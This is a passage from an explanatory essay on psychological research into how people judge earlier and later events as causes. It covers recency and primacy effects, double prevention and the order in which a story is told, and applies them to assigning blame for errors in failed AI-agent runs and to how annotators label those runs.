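Henne and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments with 5,507 participants. They found that people judged the later of two events to be more of a cause when the outcome needed both, but favoured the earlier one when either would have been enough.

People may imagine alternatives to recent events more often than to earlier ones, which could explain both results. Quillien, O'Neill and Henne make this idea precise in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*. In their model, people imagine many versions of what happened, and an event seems causal to the extent that it correlates with the outcome across those versions.

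We can apply the model to the two pairs of errors used earlier to compare ways of dividing responsibility: turning off the backups and deleting the wrong table (case A), and entering the wrong account number and the wrong amount (case B). Suppose the first error occurs in 90% of the versions someone imagines and the second in 60%, independently of each other. The correlations with failure are then:

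| | First error | Second error |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: both errors needed | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Case B: either error enough | 0.61 | 0.25 |

In case A, the backups are off in nearly every imagined version, so whether the data survives depends mostly on the deletion. In case B, the account number is wrong in nearly every version, so correcting the amount rarely helps. Correcting the account number helps 40% of the time, because the amount is right in 40% of the versions.

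Henne and colleagues also tested the assumption directly. Asking participants to imagine an alternative to the earlier event reduced the difference between the two kinds of case, and asking them to imagine an alternative to the later event increased it. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing ratings, because the researchers changed what people imagined and the causal judgments changed with it.

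Quillien and colleagues applied the model to a harder case, which Thanawala and Erb had tested in 2024. Anna puts a package without the required label on a conveyor belt. Brad turns on a scanner that would block it, Clara unplugs the scanner, and the package gets through. Philosophers call Clara's act double prevention, because she prevents something that would have prevented the outcome. People tended to treat Clara as more of a cause than Anna when Clara acted last, but the reverse when she acted earlier.

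Turning off backups is also double prevention. In our example, the agent turns off the backups and then deletes the data. If the same pattern holds for databases, people would mostly blame the deletion. If the agent had deleted the data first and then destroyed the backups, people would mostly blame the destruction of the backups, even though the company would have lost the same data through the same two acts.

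The model's estimates were consistent with the assumption about recent events. The model left the first event unchanged with probability 0.92, the second with 0.71 and the third with 0.17, and otherwise redrew the event. Its predictions correlated at 0.88 with participants' average judgments. A simpler model, in which people give higher ratings to whatever happened last, reached 0.81 but wrongly predicted the preferred cause in one of the four orders. The full model's advantage in predictive accuracy was only about one and a half standard errors, so these data favour it but don't rule out the simpler one.

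### How secure the effects are

The recency effect for independent events is well supported. *The temporality effect in counterfactual thinking about what might have been* (Byrne, Segura and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments on it with card games. *Late-Action Effect* (Ziano and Pandelaere, 2022) reports ten experiments, five of them preregistered, with 5,307 British and American participants. In sport, business and academic work, participants thought that actions closer to a final success contributed more to it than earlier actions.

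The primacy effect depends more on the task. It appears when people imagine changes to a causal chain and when they rate causes that were each enough on their own to produce the outcome. Lagnado and Channon's participants rated the later events in a chain higher, so being first isn't enough to make an event seem like the main cause.

Researchers disagree more about whether the order in which a story is told affects these judgments. In the card games of Byrne, Segura and colleagues, people changed the card of whoever had played second, even when the description mentioned that player first. But *The blame game* found in three experiments that people blamed someone more for actions mentioned first than for actions mentioned last, whatever order they had happened in. Someone writing an incident report might therefore shift the blame by choosing which action to mention first.

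### When one person does everything

Most of these experiments gave each act to a different person, so a participant who blamed the later act was also blaming one person instead of another. Segura and McCloy avoided this by having one person do everything. They told 132 students about Maria, who did three, six or nine ordinary tasks at home, such as ironing and making the beds, before going out and having a car accident. The students then completed a sentence about which task she could have left out to avoid the accident.

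With nine tasks, 26% of the students removed the last one, and no more than 10% removed any other task. With six tasks, 18% removed the last one, but this was not reliably higher than the share for most of the others. With three, the share who removed the last task was 10 points higher than the share who removed the first, but this could easily have been chance. Segura and McCloy suggest that people don't see a few unrelated chores as a sequence. The groups were small, though (the 26% represents about ten students), so it is risky to conclude much from the difference between six tasks and nine.

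In a second experiment with 117 students, eight of Maria's nine tasks were housework and one was reading a magazine. The students removed the magazine in 31% of cases when it came first, 19% when it came in the middle and 40% when it came last. Both the kind of act and its position seemed to matter.

Unlike an agent's errors, Maria's tasks were not mistakes, and none led to the next. The students said what they would change, not how much they blamed her. We also can't assume that people would judge a single agent the way they judge a team of athletes. The third athlete had an excuse for a poor performance because her teammates had already lost. An agent that ruined its own run at step 10 has a much weaker excuse for careless work at step 20, even if it knew that success was impossible.

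It's also unclear how the preference for deliberate acts applies to AI agents. People may treat an agent's delete command like arson if they think of it as a choice, or like lightning if they think of it as a malfunction. Two people could therefore agree about every step in a log and still blame different steps.

### Whether people judge rightly

An experiment can show that most people blame Cooper without showing that he deserves it. In the coin game he clearly doesn't, since he had no more control than Jones and his toss looks decisive only because it came second. It is also a mistake to blame someone more because a report mentions them first, as the order of the sentences doesn't affect what anyone did.

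Other tendencies are easier to defend. It is reasonable to blame an athlete less for a poor performance if she knew her team had already lost. Gerstenberg and Lagnado also defend blaming her for a bad score that made no difference, because the score is evidence of how she would perform when it mattered and blame may encourage her to do better next time. These are good reasons to care about her performance, but they don't make her more of a cause of that loss.

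A preference for deliberate acts makes more sense for deciding whom to punish than for working out what happened, and people may mix the two questions. Alicke (2000) argues that people react to harmful events with an immediate feeling about who is bad, then interpret the evidence in a way that supports blaming that person. If so, a high causal rating may partly reflect disapproval.

Mandel's poisoned driver supports Lewis's use of preemption to test theories of causation, because people have a firm opinion about the crash, and most theories are meant to match it. But some opinions about early and late causes change with the wording of a rule or the order of a story, and matching those does little to support a theory.

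Annotators who label failed runs may have the same habits. If two errors were both needed for a failure, they will probably find it easier to imagine the later one going differently. In Henne and colleagues' experiments, asking people to imagine an alternative to the earlier event weakened this tendency. So a simple precaution would be to have annotators write down what the agent could have done differently at each suspicious step before they choose which step to blame.
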